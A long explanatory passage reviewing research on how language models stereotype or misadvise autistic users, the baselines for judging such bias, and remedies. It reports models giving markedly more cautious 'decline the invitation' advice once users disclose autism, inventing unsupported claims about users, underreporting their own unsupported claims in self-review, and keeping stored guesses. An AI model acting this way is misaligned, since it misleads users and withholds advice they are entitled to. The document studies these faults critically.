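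A model can ask questions instead of guessing, but some autistic users dislike being questioned. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the disguised student often asked for more detail while GPT-4 answered immediately, and seven of the 11 participants found the extra exchanges off-putting. Four participants, including two of those seven, worried about GPT-4's assumptions. In the study by Carik and colleagues, one autistic Reddit user rewrote a popular "life coach" prompt because its questions made their mind go blank.

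General reminders that autistic people vary don't help much either. Another Reddit user complained that ChatGPT sometimes answered questions about autism with a standard passage about how varied the spectrum is, which they found limiting and frustrating.

### The case against asking a chatbot at all

Autistics for Autistics, a Canadian self-advocacy organisation, rejects better chatbot advice as the right goal. Its board published *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (A4A Ontario, 2026) on 22 November 2026. The board objects most strongly to therapy in which a child as young as three plays with an AI toy while the therapist watches on monitors from another room. It argues that such programmes save therapy centres money and deprive children of the human contact they most need. It also opposes AI friendships and relationships in general,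 because "People need people".

The statement offers little evidence for its broader claims, and a board can't speak for every autistic person. In *I Embrace My Robot Overlords (and ChatGPT)* (2023), an essay published by Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, the writer said ChatGPT had revolutionised their life and that their only fear was that its owners would take it away. An adult who asks for help with an email is also in a very different position from a three-year-old in therapy.

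Even so, the objection applies to some of the uses autistic people describe. One autistic Reddit user said daily chats with ChatGPT were their only social contact and made them less lonely. Another worried about giving up real friends because ChatGPT was so much easier, and planned to set limits. For someone in that position, asking a chatbot may itself be the safe choice that makes them miss an opportunity, even if the chatbot tells them to go to the party. One worker in the study by Jang and colleagues preferred to ask friends and mentors, partly because asking showed that he respected their opinion and helped him build relationships. Asking a chatbot can't do either, however good its advice is. But five of the other workers said they had nobody to ask.

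## What would a correct description be measured against?

In the audit by Wohn and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining an invitation in about 74 per cent of its answers when users disclosed autism and 15.5 per cent when they did not. To judge whether either rate is right, we would first need to establish what it should have been.

Suppose researchers put the same invitations to a fair sample of autistic adults, who declined 60 per cent of them. Claude's advice after disclosure would then be about 14 percentage points too cautious, and its advice without disclosure about 45 points too encouraging, so the advice that looked like stereotyping would be closer to the adults' own choices. If they declined only 30 per cent, the advice without disclosure would be closer. The two would be equally far off at about 45 per cent, halfway between Claude's two figures.

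The turning point differs between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash also recommended declining in 74 per cent of its answers after users disclosed autism, but in 40 per cent without disclosure, so its turning point is 57 per cent. If autistic adults would decline half of the invitations, disclosing autism would bring Claude's advice closer to their choices and move Gemini's further away, even though the two models recommended declining equally often after disclosure.

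Critics of language models use at least five baselines: population statistics, what members of a group say about themselves, the answer a model gives when the user doesn't disclose belonging to the group, equal treatment of groups, and the evidence the individual user has supplied. The same answer can be correct by one baseline and incorrect by another.

### Population statistics

A factual claim about a group can be hard to check against a count, because published figures can differ widely. A model might state, for example, that most autistic people have an intellectual disability, which researchers often define as an IQ below about 70. *Selection bias on intellectual ability in autism research* (Russell, Mandy and colleagues, 2019) puts the worldwide share at about 50 per cent. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues,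 2025), an American government monitoring report, gives 39.6 per cent for eight-year-olds in 2022. Another study, which used linked records of people aged up to 27, estimated 25.6 per cent. A model could therefore answer "half", "two in five" or "a quarter", and each answer would have published support.

The American figure covers only the 61.4 per cent of autistic children whose records contained information about their cognitive ability. The true share could be anywhere from 24 per cent, if none of the other children had an intellectual disability, to 63 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but untested children may well differ from tested ones. The share with an intellectual disability also varied by race, from 31.2 per cent of multiracial autistic children to 52.8 per cent of Black autistic children.

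The diagnosed population changes as doctors diagnose more people. Russell and colleagues cite a Californian study covering 1992 to 2002, in which the chances of an autism diagnosis rose fifteenfold for children whom researchers called "high-functioning" and only fourfold for the rest. So a statistic that was accurate for one generation may be wrong for the next.

Many questions, such as how many autistic people enjoy parties, have no official statistic. Even a true statistic can mislead readers about its cause. Research has generally found that more than half of autistic people have no job, but this may reflect employers' decisions as much as autistic people's abilities or wishes.

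Even an accurate statistic about a group is a poor guide to advising its members. Suppose again that autistic adults would decline 60 per cent of invitations, and that a model knows nothing else about the user. If it recommends declining in a random 60 per cent of its answers, it matches the group's rate but agrees with the user's own choice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always recommends declining agrees 60 per cent of the time. The first model would simulate a group of survey participants better, while the second would be slightly better at predicting each user's choice. Neither percentage measures whether the user would be glad of the choice afterwards.

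### What members say about themselves

Autistic people know things about autistic life that outsiders don't, and statistics can't show whether a description matches their experience. Researchers therefore define misportrayal by comparison with group members' own accounts. But those accounts also come from only a sample of the group. Bombieri and colleagues, for instance, compared models with disabled people who had chosen to post on Reddit.

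*Representativeness of autistic samples in studies recruiting through social media* (Rødgaard, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) examined 36 studies that had recruited at least some of their autistic participants through social media. The table compares the median study with what other research suggests about autistic people in general.

| Characteristic | Median study using social media | Estimate from other research |
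|---|---|---|
| Ratio of men to women | 1 to 1.6 | About 3 to 1 |
| College or university degree | 60% | Below the general public's 45 to 49% |
| Unemployed | 29% | More than 50% |
| Average age at diagnosis | 29.8 years | No good estimate, but many receive a diagnosis in childhood |

The estimates in the last column also have problems. If doctors overlook autistic women, the true ratio of men to women is lower than three to one, and samples from social media may correct part of the error. Women are more likely than men to answer surveys of any kind, but Rødgaard and colleagues consider that effect too small to explain such a large reversal in the ratio. The figures on education are harder to dismiss. Participants were more likely than the general public to have a degree, whereas earlier research found that autistic people tend to do less well in education.

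Recruiting in more places does not necessarily solve this. *Cross-cultural variation in experiences of acceptance, camouflaging and mental health difficulties* surveyed autistic adults in eight countries, aiming for a more diverse sample, but 48 per cent of its respondents had a university education and 86 per cent were verbal.

It can also be unclear who belongs to the group. Dolan (2025), in *New study finds online self-reports may not accurately reflect clinical autism diagnoses*, describes research that compared adults who reported many autistic traits in online surveys with adults who had a formal diagnosis. The two groups reported similar traits but differed in their mental health symptoms and in how they behaved during social tasks. A baseline built from online questionnaires may therefore partly describe people who are not autistic, but excluding everyone without a diagnosis would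 leave out some autistic people.

### Who is missing from autism research

Samples from outside social media are also skewed. Russell and colleagues reviewed 301 studies published in four leading autism journals in 2016. They included only studies whose titles presented them as about autism in general, not a subgroup.

Only 165 of the studies gave enough information about intellectual disability. In these, an estimated 6 per cent of the autistic participants had an intellectual disability, compared with between a quarter and a half of the autistic population. Some studies had deliberately excluded people with intellectual disabilities, but leaving those studies out raised the figure only to 11 per cent. In the 50 studies that reported whether participants could speak, about 2 per cent spoke little or not at all.

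Readers of the research seldom learn about this gap. Of the studies with a clearly skewed sample, only 31 per cent mentioned the skew as a limitation. Russell and colleagues also checked 187 later publications that cited studies with no intellectually disabled participants, and 91 per cent of the citations treated the findings as true of autistic people in general. Language models overgeneralise in much the same way when they summarise research, and a model that learns from these papers can also repeat the human authors' error and cite a respectable source for it.

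The resulting error can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of autistic adults without an intellectual disability live independently, and 20 per cent of those with one do. A survey in which 6 per cent of participants have an intellectual disability would find that 76 per cent live independently. But if 40 per cent of all autistic adults have an intellectual disability, the correct figure is 56 per cent. A critic who used the survey as a baseline would wrongly mark down a model that answered 56 per cent.

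The missing participants matter less for some kinds of advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about going for drinks with colleagues has a job and can type a question, so a survey of employed autistic adults who use the internet might be close to the right baseline. The same survey would be a bad baseline for a school essay about what autistic people are like.

The review covers only one year and leaves out journals devoted to intellectual disability, where the researchers expect a better balance.

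### May parents speak for people who do not answer surveys?

An obvious remedy is to ask parents and other carers. A European survey, *Intervention Services for Autistic Adults*, collected answers from autistic adults and from carers on behalf of others. Most of the adults who answered for themselves were attending or had completed university or college. Of those whose carers answered, 36 per cent needed a high level of support in daily life. Without the carers, the survey would have gathered much less information about people with such needs.

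Autistic people and parents disagree about whether parents should have this role, a dispute Akbulut and Bird outline in the introduction to their Twitter study. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues accused both self-advocacy groups and other autism organisations of "partial representation". They argued that self-advocacy groups claim to speak for all autistic people but may mainly amplify those who can speak for themselves. They recommended that organisations seek the endorsement of parents and carers who know first-hand what severely disabled autistic people need.

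Benjamin and colleagues replied that parents can't reliably represent their children's interests, so organisations should prioritise the views autistic people express. Buturovic argued that parents deserve representation in their own right, not only as spokespeople for their children.

The dispute has practical consequences. Leading self-advocacy groups opposed a proposal in the United States to subsidise personal locating devices for families with autistic children, while parents insisted that the devices could stop children from getting lost or wandering into danger. A model asked "What do autistic people think of tracking devices?" can draw on plenty of text from both sides, but probably very little from the children who would wear them.

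The usual definition of misportrayal treats parents as outsiders, but it provides no standard for a person who has never given an account of their life, because there is no self-description for the model to match. Other autistic people are members of the same group, but a lecturer who dislikes eye contact may know little about the life of a man who needs help to eat and dress. His mother knows far more about his days, but she has interests of her own, such as sleep and relief from worry.

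Parents are more convincing when they report an autistic child's behavior than when they speak on the child's behalf. A mother can report that her son leaves the room whenever the dishwasher starts, and a researcher can check this, but she has much weaker grounds for claiming that he would want a cure.

Surveys also miss many people who could answer another way. Russell and colleagues point out that many autistic people with intellectual disabilities do not speak but can use electronic devices to express what they want, and that an intellectual disability doesn't always prevent someone from consenting to research. Including them takes more time and money for things like home visits and adapted questions. Parents' accounts would still be the main source for some people, but for fewer than present surveys suggest.

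### The answer without a disclosure

Many researchers avoid the problem of finding a fair sample by comparing a model's output with and without a label, as in the disclosure gap. This method takes few resources and reliably detects when a label changes the output.

Its weakness is that it treats the ordinary answer as correct. Claude's 15.5 per cent was well below the other five models' figures, and many tired people who are not autistic might also want to stay at home more often than that.

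A model's ordinary answer, given without any cues about the user's identity, may not be neutral either. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to infer a user's race from requests that gave no sign of it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered that the race was unknown. For Llama and OLMo, comparing the answer given to a Black user with the ordinary answer is therefore close to comparing it with the answer given to a White user. Models may also treat users as non-autistic unless told otherwise, but the researchers did not test this.

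### Different signals of the same group

Tonneau and colleagues mainly asked whether it matters how a model learns which group a user belongs to. They began with 501 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law, and expanded them to 14,440. In one request, a user with unexplained weight loss asked whether to see a doctor. The right answer never depended on race or gender, so any difference between groups counted as bias.

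The researchers then signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female. Some prompts stated this in a note about the user, and others gave a first name such as Tyrone. A third set began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group. For race, they also translated the requests into African American English. This produced 14.8 million prompts in all.

Researchers measured how far a signal of race in each prompt shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without any signal. The shifts correlated on average at about 0.66 when two different kinds of signal indicated the same race, and at about 0.98 when the same kind of signal indicated different races. How a prompt signalled race therefore affected the answers more than which race it signalled.

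Conclusions about bias therefore depended on the signal used. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one signal suggested that Black users got more favourable answers and another suggested that White users did, with a clear statistical difference between the two. Signals for gender also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine combinations. A test that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals in 32.4 per cent of cases for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

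Tonneau and colleagues take this to mean that a test with one signal would get the direction of the bias wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That assumes the direction shown by most signals is correct. With four to seven signals, each equally likely to point either way, about 31 to 34 per cent would still disagree with the majority. The figure for race is therefore what one would expect if there were no overall direction. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, so some of the reversals may involve very small effects.

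However, the disagreements followed a pattern. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations for race, while names rarely did. One reason for the disagreements is that models often fail to connect a signal with a group. GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99 per cent of prompts that stated the user was Black, but in only 9 to 36 per cent of those with a name common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names. A test that relies on names may find little bias because the model seldom infers the user's race from them.

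A signal such as dialect can also change more than the user's apparent group. OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers to requests in dialect differed from its ordinary answers more than any other model's did. The researchers found that the complexity of the language affected the answers in every combination of model and task, so part of the apparent response to race may be a response to sentence length and vocabulary.

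All five wordings in the audit of advice to autistic users stated outright that the user was autistic. A user might instead mention a special interest, describe a bad reaction to supermarket lighting, or write very literally. A model might not change its advice in the same way, or at all, in response to these cues.

### Equal treatment

Another baseline requires a model to treat two groups alike, whether or not its answers are correct. This catches arbitrary discrimination, but a model can pass by being equally wrong about everyone, for example by giving all users the same bad advice.

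The opposite failure is treating groups alike when they differ in a way that matters. Wang and colleagues, whose study included the hijab and baseball cap example, call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness". For instance, the American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model's answers about it should differ for the two. The researchers report that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for both sexes. They also criticise one existing test for requiring equal willingness to date people of any gender or age.

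They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguished between two groups, and in the other half it treated them alike. They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

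A good model needs high scores for both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that treats everybody alike scores 0 for difference awareness. A model that makes every correct distinction, but also distinguishes between groups in all the other questions, scores a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models between September and December 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions, where guessing would score about 0.33. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer to neither sex when it was told to be fair.

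Four of the eight sets include questions that depend on values as well as facts, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. The researchers advise against averaging scores across the sets, because each set reflects different values. Anyone who designs a test of difference awareness therefore still has to decide which differences matter, and has to state that decision openly.

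In some cases, it is fairly easy to say whether a model should take a user's autism into account. A model should recognise that an autistic user may want an instruction such as "be approachable" spelled out. It should ignore autism when advising whether the user is clever enough to solve a problem at work, and the six models in the audit largely did. The invitation to drinks is harder to classify, because only information about the person can show whether autism matters to the decision.

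### What the user has said

The remaining baseline is what the user's own words support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user and sorted it into one of four categories.

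| Category | Claim about the user | What the user had said |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing last weekend and found it amazing |
| Reasonably inferred | Might be a night owl | Was still watching a series at 4 a.m. |
| Stereotyped | Has a modern, functional flat | Works as a software engineer |
| Fabricated | Wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure | Went climbing and has a cat |

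Of 143,616 claims, 41.8 per cent were stereotyped or fabricated. The rate ranged from 35.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5 per cent. On average, 31.1 per cent of a model's claims were fabricated and 10.5 per cent were stereotyped.

This method avoids most problems with the other baselines. It needs no fair sample of software engineers, and nobody has to decide who may speak for them. It also catches claims that are true of most of the group but that the user never made. If an autistic user says only that they are tired, a model has no basis for saying that they find bars unbearably loud, even though sensory sensitivity is common among autistic people.

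For the same reason, a correct guess can still count as stereotyped. Sun and colleagues wrote a full profile of each user, but their four categories depend only on the three facts. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model had grounds for a claim, but it doesn't show how often the model was wrong or whether a user would have minded.

The tasks also encouraged guessing. When the user asked what the model thought their home looked like, 57.8 per cent of the claims were stereotyped or fabricated, compared with 27.0 per cent for the birthday present task. When Sun and colleagues asked models to list what they could infer from the facts, only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the claims were incorrect. The overall rate of 41.8 per cent therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and the researchers accept that it is an upper limit for tasks that call for some invention.

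The line between a reasonable inference and a stereotype is also debatable. A human checker who sorted 400 of the claims agreed with Claude on 89.8 per cent, which suggests that the categories are usable, but both could be applying a doubtful rule. For example, one late night is weak evidence that somebody is a night owl, and it is unclear why that inference is more reasonable than some that the method rejects.

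The method's most serious gap for advice is that a recommendation may make no claim about the user. "Decline politely and get some rest", for example, contains nothing that a judge could classify as a stereotype. The method could detect a stereotype in the reason a model gives, but not a tendency to recommend staying at home far more often to autistic users. Detecting that tendency still requires comparing the advice given to autistic and other users, and judging it requires one of the other baselines.

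### Why practitioners struggle with existing measures

People who test commercial systems face these choices with less time and more pressure. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 practitioners, conducted between June and August 2024, about their attempts to measure how language models depict social groups. Half worked for large technology companies, and others worked for start-ups, large companies outside the technology industry and a non-profit organisation.

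Eleven of the 12 described problems with validity, meaning that a test might not measure what its users think it measures. Some datasets contained wrong labels, and definitions of representational harm varied between tests. Eleven also found public tests too general for their products. Generic sentences are of little use for testing a customer service chatbot, and the label "hate speech" doesn't help much if the data omit which group the speech was about.

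Six practitioners were wary of public tests because a model might have seen the questions during training and could then score well without behaving well. Some used a public test only as inspiration for a private one. This protects the questions but makes it harder for outsiders to compare products or check a company's results. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), a fuller account of the interviews, reports that practitioners often wanted to use public tests but could not.

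The interviewers may have pushed both counts towards 12 by reading out a list of possible problems, including validity and lack of specificity, and asking about any that a practitioner had not raised. Confidentiality agreements also kept some people from taking part or from answering every question.

Nine of the 12 felt that representational harms required more or different information than harms such as privacy violations. Six mentioned the need for context. Two saw less commercial reason to measure representational harms, and some said their colleagues thought testing was not worthwhile because models with safety training were so unlikely to produce openly demeaning text. A company that tests only for openly demeaning text would not flag a polite recommendation to stay at home.

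## What reduces misrepresentation, and what does it cost?

A developer can change the text a model learns from, the training that follows, or how the model handles a conversation. Early changes affect every later answer, but they need data that is very scarce for small groups. Late changes are cheaper for the developer but often leave more work to the user.

### Text by members of the group

If outsiders' text causes misportrayal, adding members' own text should reduce it. In *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea on small models that are now old. They asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. Each pair applied a stereotype to a queer person in one sentence and to a straight or cisgender person in the other. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher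 probability to the sentence about the queer person, so 50 means no preference. Twenty models averaged 66.5.

The researchers then continued training 16 of the models on about 4.1 million sentences, either from news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or from tweets. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. (The paper reports slightly larger falls because it miscalculates the change for one model.)

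Half of the models trained on tweets ended up below 50, even though the second average looks almost perfect. The largest version of GPT-2 went from 66 to 37, so after training it attached the stereotypes more readily to straight people. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what such a score means in practice. The training also helped much less with stereotypes about smaller subgroups, such as asexual and non-binary people.

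The experiment also doesn't show that authorship made the difference. The researchers found the tweets through hashtags, many of them from campaigns against anti-trans laws, and did not check who had written them. Straight supporters use those hashtags too. The tweets may have worked better than the news because they were more supportive, whoever wrote them. A similar collection about autism would probably over-represent advocates, as Akbulut and Bird's Twitter sample did.

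Members of a group can also contribute labels, which take far less text. After the AUTALIC study of hostile Reddit sentences, Rizvi and colleagues used a version of the labels that gave more weight to annotators who were autistic or who showed accepting attitudes on standard psychological tests. This favours people who are likely to recognise an insult, but it also builds one view of autism into what counts as a correct label, because annotators with less accepting attitudes are given less weight.

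The researchers used these labels to test models and did not retrain any. Adding labelled examples to the prompt takes almost no effort, but Rizvi and colleagues found mixed results. Good labels are also hard to produce. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes a design session in which the annotators simplified the labelling scheme themselves, after several rounds of labelling with different schemes.

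*DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability harms developed with community participation, used four annotators and acknowledges that they cannot represent the full diversity of disabled people's views. It recommends that future work separate outputs that no model should ever produce from those on which preferences differ. A slur would belong in the first category, and advice to skip a party would probably belong in the second.

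### Who rates the answers

Post-training usually depends on whichever raters sign up. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose a panel of raters the way citizens' assemblies choose members, by a lottery with quotas. The 145 raters on the panel roughly matched American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The researchers trained one version of Llama only on the panel's preferences and another on all the raters' preferences, weighting each rater in proportion to their chance of being picked.

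The researchers compared the models against 75 principles from a separate representative panel of Americans. The model trained on the lottery panel ranked first under all six methods of combining the results, and the weighted version beat a model trained on everyone equally. The advantage grew with model size, up to the largest tested, at 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). But training on the panel alone discards everyone else's ratings, which makes training less stable. Weighting keeps those ratings but helped less.

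A representative panel reduces misrepresentation less for a small minority. The quotas did not include disability. Even if they had, a panel of 145 would include only about four autistic people, assuming 3 per cent of adults are autistic. The panel would represent the public fairly, but its ratings would still mostly reward portrayals that match what non-autistic people think autistic people are like.

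A developer could instead collect more ratings from the group itself. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gathered ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on different groups' ratings. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Training on women's ratings improved the results by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's.

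But members of the same group often disagreed about what was toxic, with agreement within each group between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is full agreement. A majority vote hides this disagreement. When Ali and colleagues trained on every rating, toxicity fell by about 53 per cent more than when they trained on the majority vote. Part of that gain may come from having more training data, because there were about three times as many ratings as answers. A less toxic description also isn't necessarily more accurate.

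Raters can only reward answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, but if the model offers four secular replies, their choice can't reveal that preference.

One study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15 per cent of cases, on average. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, but asking a model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent. Models also learned people's differing preferences better from sets of answers written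 this way than from sets that combined the ordinary answers of 21 models. The researchers used the method to build a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

This remedy takes little extra work and could apply to advice for autistic users. If every candidate reply to a tired autistic user recommends rest, an autistic rater who would have preferred some encouragement cannot teach the model that preference. However, the study tested broad values such as religious tradition and personal autonomy. A model that gives varied replies about faith might still repeat the same stereotype in every reply about autism.

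*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether models could stand in for missing raters, using 11 models before and after instruction-tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Telling the base models which group a rater belonged to moved their judgements closer to that group's real ones, whichever group it was. After instruction-tuning, the same information moved the models' judgements of offensiveness further from the real ones for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The tuned models rated text as more offensive whichever group the prompt named, largely regardless of how much that group really differed from the average.

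### Training on the spread of answers

Better raters do not necessarily prevent flattening, because a model can learn to give one typical answer even from a perfectly fair sample. Another option is to train for distributional pluralism, which means that if 70 per cent of a population holds an opinion, the model should express it 70 per cent of the time (*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, 2026).

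Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces a survey question about how much priority the American government should give to spending more on education. About 54 per cent of people chose "a top priority", 34 per cent "important", 8 per cent "lower" and 4 per cent "should not be done". A model that learned only the most common answer would say "a top priority" every time. To teach it the whole spread, a developer can use this penalty:

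penalty = sum over the options of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is zero only if the two match for every option. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.44 for a model that gives the four options 90, 8, 1 and 1 per cent, and about 0.004 for one that gives them 50, 35, 10 and 5 per cent.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used this penalty to train four models on 3,229 survey questions, with separate results for 22 groups of Americans. They measured how far the models' answers were from people's on new questions, giving partial credit for a neighbouring option. Training reduced this distance by 32 to 46 per cent compared with the best alternative method for each model.

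For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, training reduced the distance by about a third, from 0.138 to 0.094. Dividing answers equally among the options would score 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same people would score about 0.031. The trained model was therefore still about three times as far from the public as a real survey would be.

The improvement was similar across groups. In the smallest model, training closed between 38 and 54 per cent of the gap for each of the 22 groups. The researchers suspect this is because every group supplied the same number of training examples, unlike in an ordinary corpus. The model also improved for groups absent from the training data, including every age group.

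The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Suh and colleagues estimate that reducing one model's distance to 0.07 would take 25 times as many survey results. They defined groups by traits such as education, region and politics, for which large surveys exist. Comparable data about autistic adults would be expensive to collect and could have the same gaps as existing autism research.

Training on surveys can also damage other abilities. Jo trained a very small Llama model on 70 per cent of a set of 1,506 survey questions. The average distance between the model's answers and people's was originally 0.22. After training, it was 0.13 on questions held back for testing. Choosing the best single temperature for the untrained model reduced the distance only to 0.17. But the trained model did worse on a general-knowledge exam in almost all the subjects that Jo reports.

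A second version learned from the quiz show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. It did better on the exam but could no longer tell jokes. It would write "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" and stop. About a third of its stories broke off early, probably because it had learned to give answers of only a few words. A larger model might lose less of these abilities, and a developer could keep a separate model for simulating surveys. A separate model would be sensible anyway, since matching a group's spread of answers is a poor way to advise one of its members.

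### When a correction goes too far

Of the answers that Ali and colleagues' participants rated as emotionally aware, 33.5 per cent were also rated as stereotypically biased. A developer who rewarded only warmth would therefore also reward some stereotypes. This is one way that training could produce the positive idealisation that Bombieri and colleagues describe.

Dropping the safety training may not help either. When Rizvi and colleagues had models rewrite Reddit sentences as an autistic person and as a neurotypical one, most models wrote nearly the same thing for both. The exception was Dolphin Mistral, which was adapted to answer without the usual restrictions. It clearly distinguished the two, but by inventing material that fitted a stereotype of each. The researchers conclude that better prompts cannot solve the problem, but they tested only small models, so this may not be true of leading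 ones.

A developer who wants to avoid overcorrection has to test for omissions as well as offensive content. For example, a toxicity score would not have revealed the problem with the cheerful posts GPT-4o-mini wrote in the voice of a person with depression.

### What a user can do

Users can change what they tell a model. One participant in the interviews by Wohn and colleagues suggested describing relevant traits instead of stating a diagnosis. The audit gives this some support, since GPT-4o-mini was less cautious about invitations with users who called themselves introverted or shy than with users who said they were autistic.

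But a trait can be a crude label too. Gemini's advice about comforting a friend changed drastically depending on whether users said they had good or poor social skills. A fact directly relevant to the decision, such as "I can manage about an hour in a loud bar", should leave the model with less to guess. The audit did not include messages like this, so whether models use such facts well is still untested.

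Another participant recommended asking the same question with and without disclosing autism and comparing the answers. A single comparison can mislead because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates for declining invitations were 74.3 per cent with disclosure and 15.5 per cent without. At those rates, if the two answers are independent, one comparison would show the change 63 per cent of the time (0.743 × 0.845), no difference 33 per cent of the time and a difference in the wrong direction 4 per cent of the time.

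That was the largest change in the audit. The figures for Gemini's dating advice were 33 and 29 per cent, so a single comparison would show the correct direction of change 23 per cent of the time and the wrong direction 19 per cent of the time. To learn anything about a change that small, a user would have to ask many times, in separate conversations with the model's memory turned off.

Explicit instructions are easier, and in the tests by Gupta and Buryi they reduced advice to mask, while a user profile alone did not. But the user has to know what to ask for, and someone who has always masked may not think to ask.

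### Can a model check its own guesses?

A system could save users some of this work by reviewing its claims about them before using or storing those claims. Sun and colleagues also had each model review its own answers for stereotyped or fabricated claims. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 per cent of its claims as unsupported, while the independent judge flagged 49 per cent. Across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest of their own claims tended to make the most unsupported ones. This pattern is uncertain because there were so few models, and the confidence interval just includes no relationship.

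The reviews were more useful for comparing claims from the same model. Given one supported and one unsupported claim, a model's review would rank them correctly 58 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer could use self-review to filter out some unsupported claims but should not use it to decide which model is safest.

Guesses matter more if a chatbot remembers them. In a small trial with two invented users, the researchers had models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Most models added 5 to 15 new guesses per round. The five models that accumulated guesses fastest removed at most 5 per cent of their earlier ones. The researchers had instructed the models to preserve what they had stored, so ordinary systems may behave better. But a guess that an autistic user dislikes parties could affect advice long after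 the conversation that prompted it.

### The proposals of Wohn and colleagues

Wohn and colleagues suggest three ways to handle the conflict between protecting autistic users and opening up opportunities for them. The first is to train models to separate a user's identity from their intent. A user who says they are exhausted and asks whether to push themselves to attend an event may be looking for permission to rest, but the model should infer this from the wording of the request, not from the disclosure "I am autistic". Developers could label training examples in which the recommendation depends mainly on the disclosure, so that the model learns to treat autism as background information instead of a reason for caution.

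This would address the fault the audit measured, but somebody would have to decide which recommendations depend too much on the disclosure. The researchers acknowledge that no large dataset yet records how autistic and neurotypical people judge models' answers. Developers might also overcorrect and produce a model that ignores autism even when it matters.

Their second proposal is a setting for caution, such as a slider between comfort and challenge. Most chatbots offer only a button to try again, which produces a different answer but doesn't let the user say what was wrong with the last one. Activation steering could make the slider possible by adjusting a model's internal numbers while it generates an answer, pushing the answer towards a chosen quality without retraining. The researchers warn that a slider leaves the decision to people who may have asked for help because they did not know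 what kind of support they needed.

The third approach is to show the range of answers a model might give, together with its reasons. A chatbot could report that it would recommend staying at home in 74 of 100 answers, and in 16 of 100 if the user had not mentioned autism. Users would not have to ask repeatedly, but generating so many answers takes more computing power. Users might also mistake the 74 per cent, which describes only the model, for the share of experts or autistic people who would stay at home. The interviews also suggested that a reassuring reason can make people less critical of a pattern they had just noticed.

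Wohn and colleagues also apply five principles of consent, which Im and colleagues had earlier proposed for online interaction in general.

| Disclosure should be | What this would require | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The model uses only what the user has chosen to share | Future models may infer autism from other information |
| Informed | The user knows how the system stores the disclosure and how it affects answers | The effects are hard to predict, even for experts |
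| Revertible | The user can withdraw the disclosure without deleting the conversation | Guesses based on it may remain in the model's memory |
| Specific | The user can explain which traits matter, and the model asks if unsure | Explanations and questions take effort |
| Unburdensome | Getting suitable advice takes little work | Less work usually means less specific information |

The last two conflict, as the researchers acknowledge. Some participants wanted a form or menu where they could enter their traits once instead of repeating them, but people's needs change from day to day. Another participant preferred temporary chats because she did not want one disclosure to shape every later answer.

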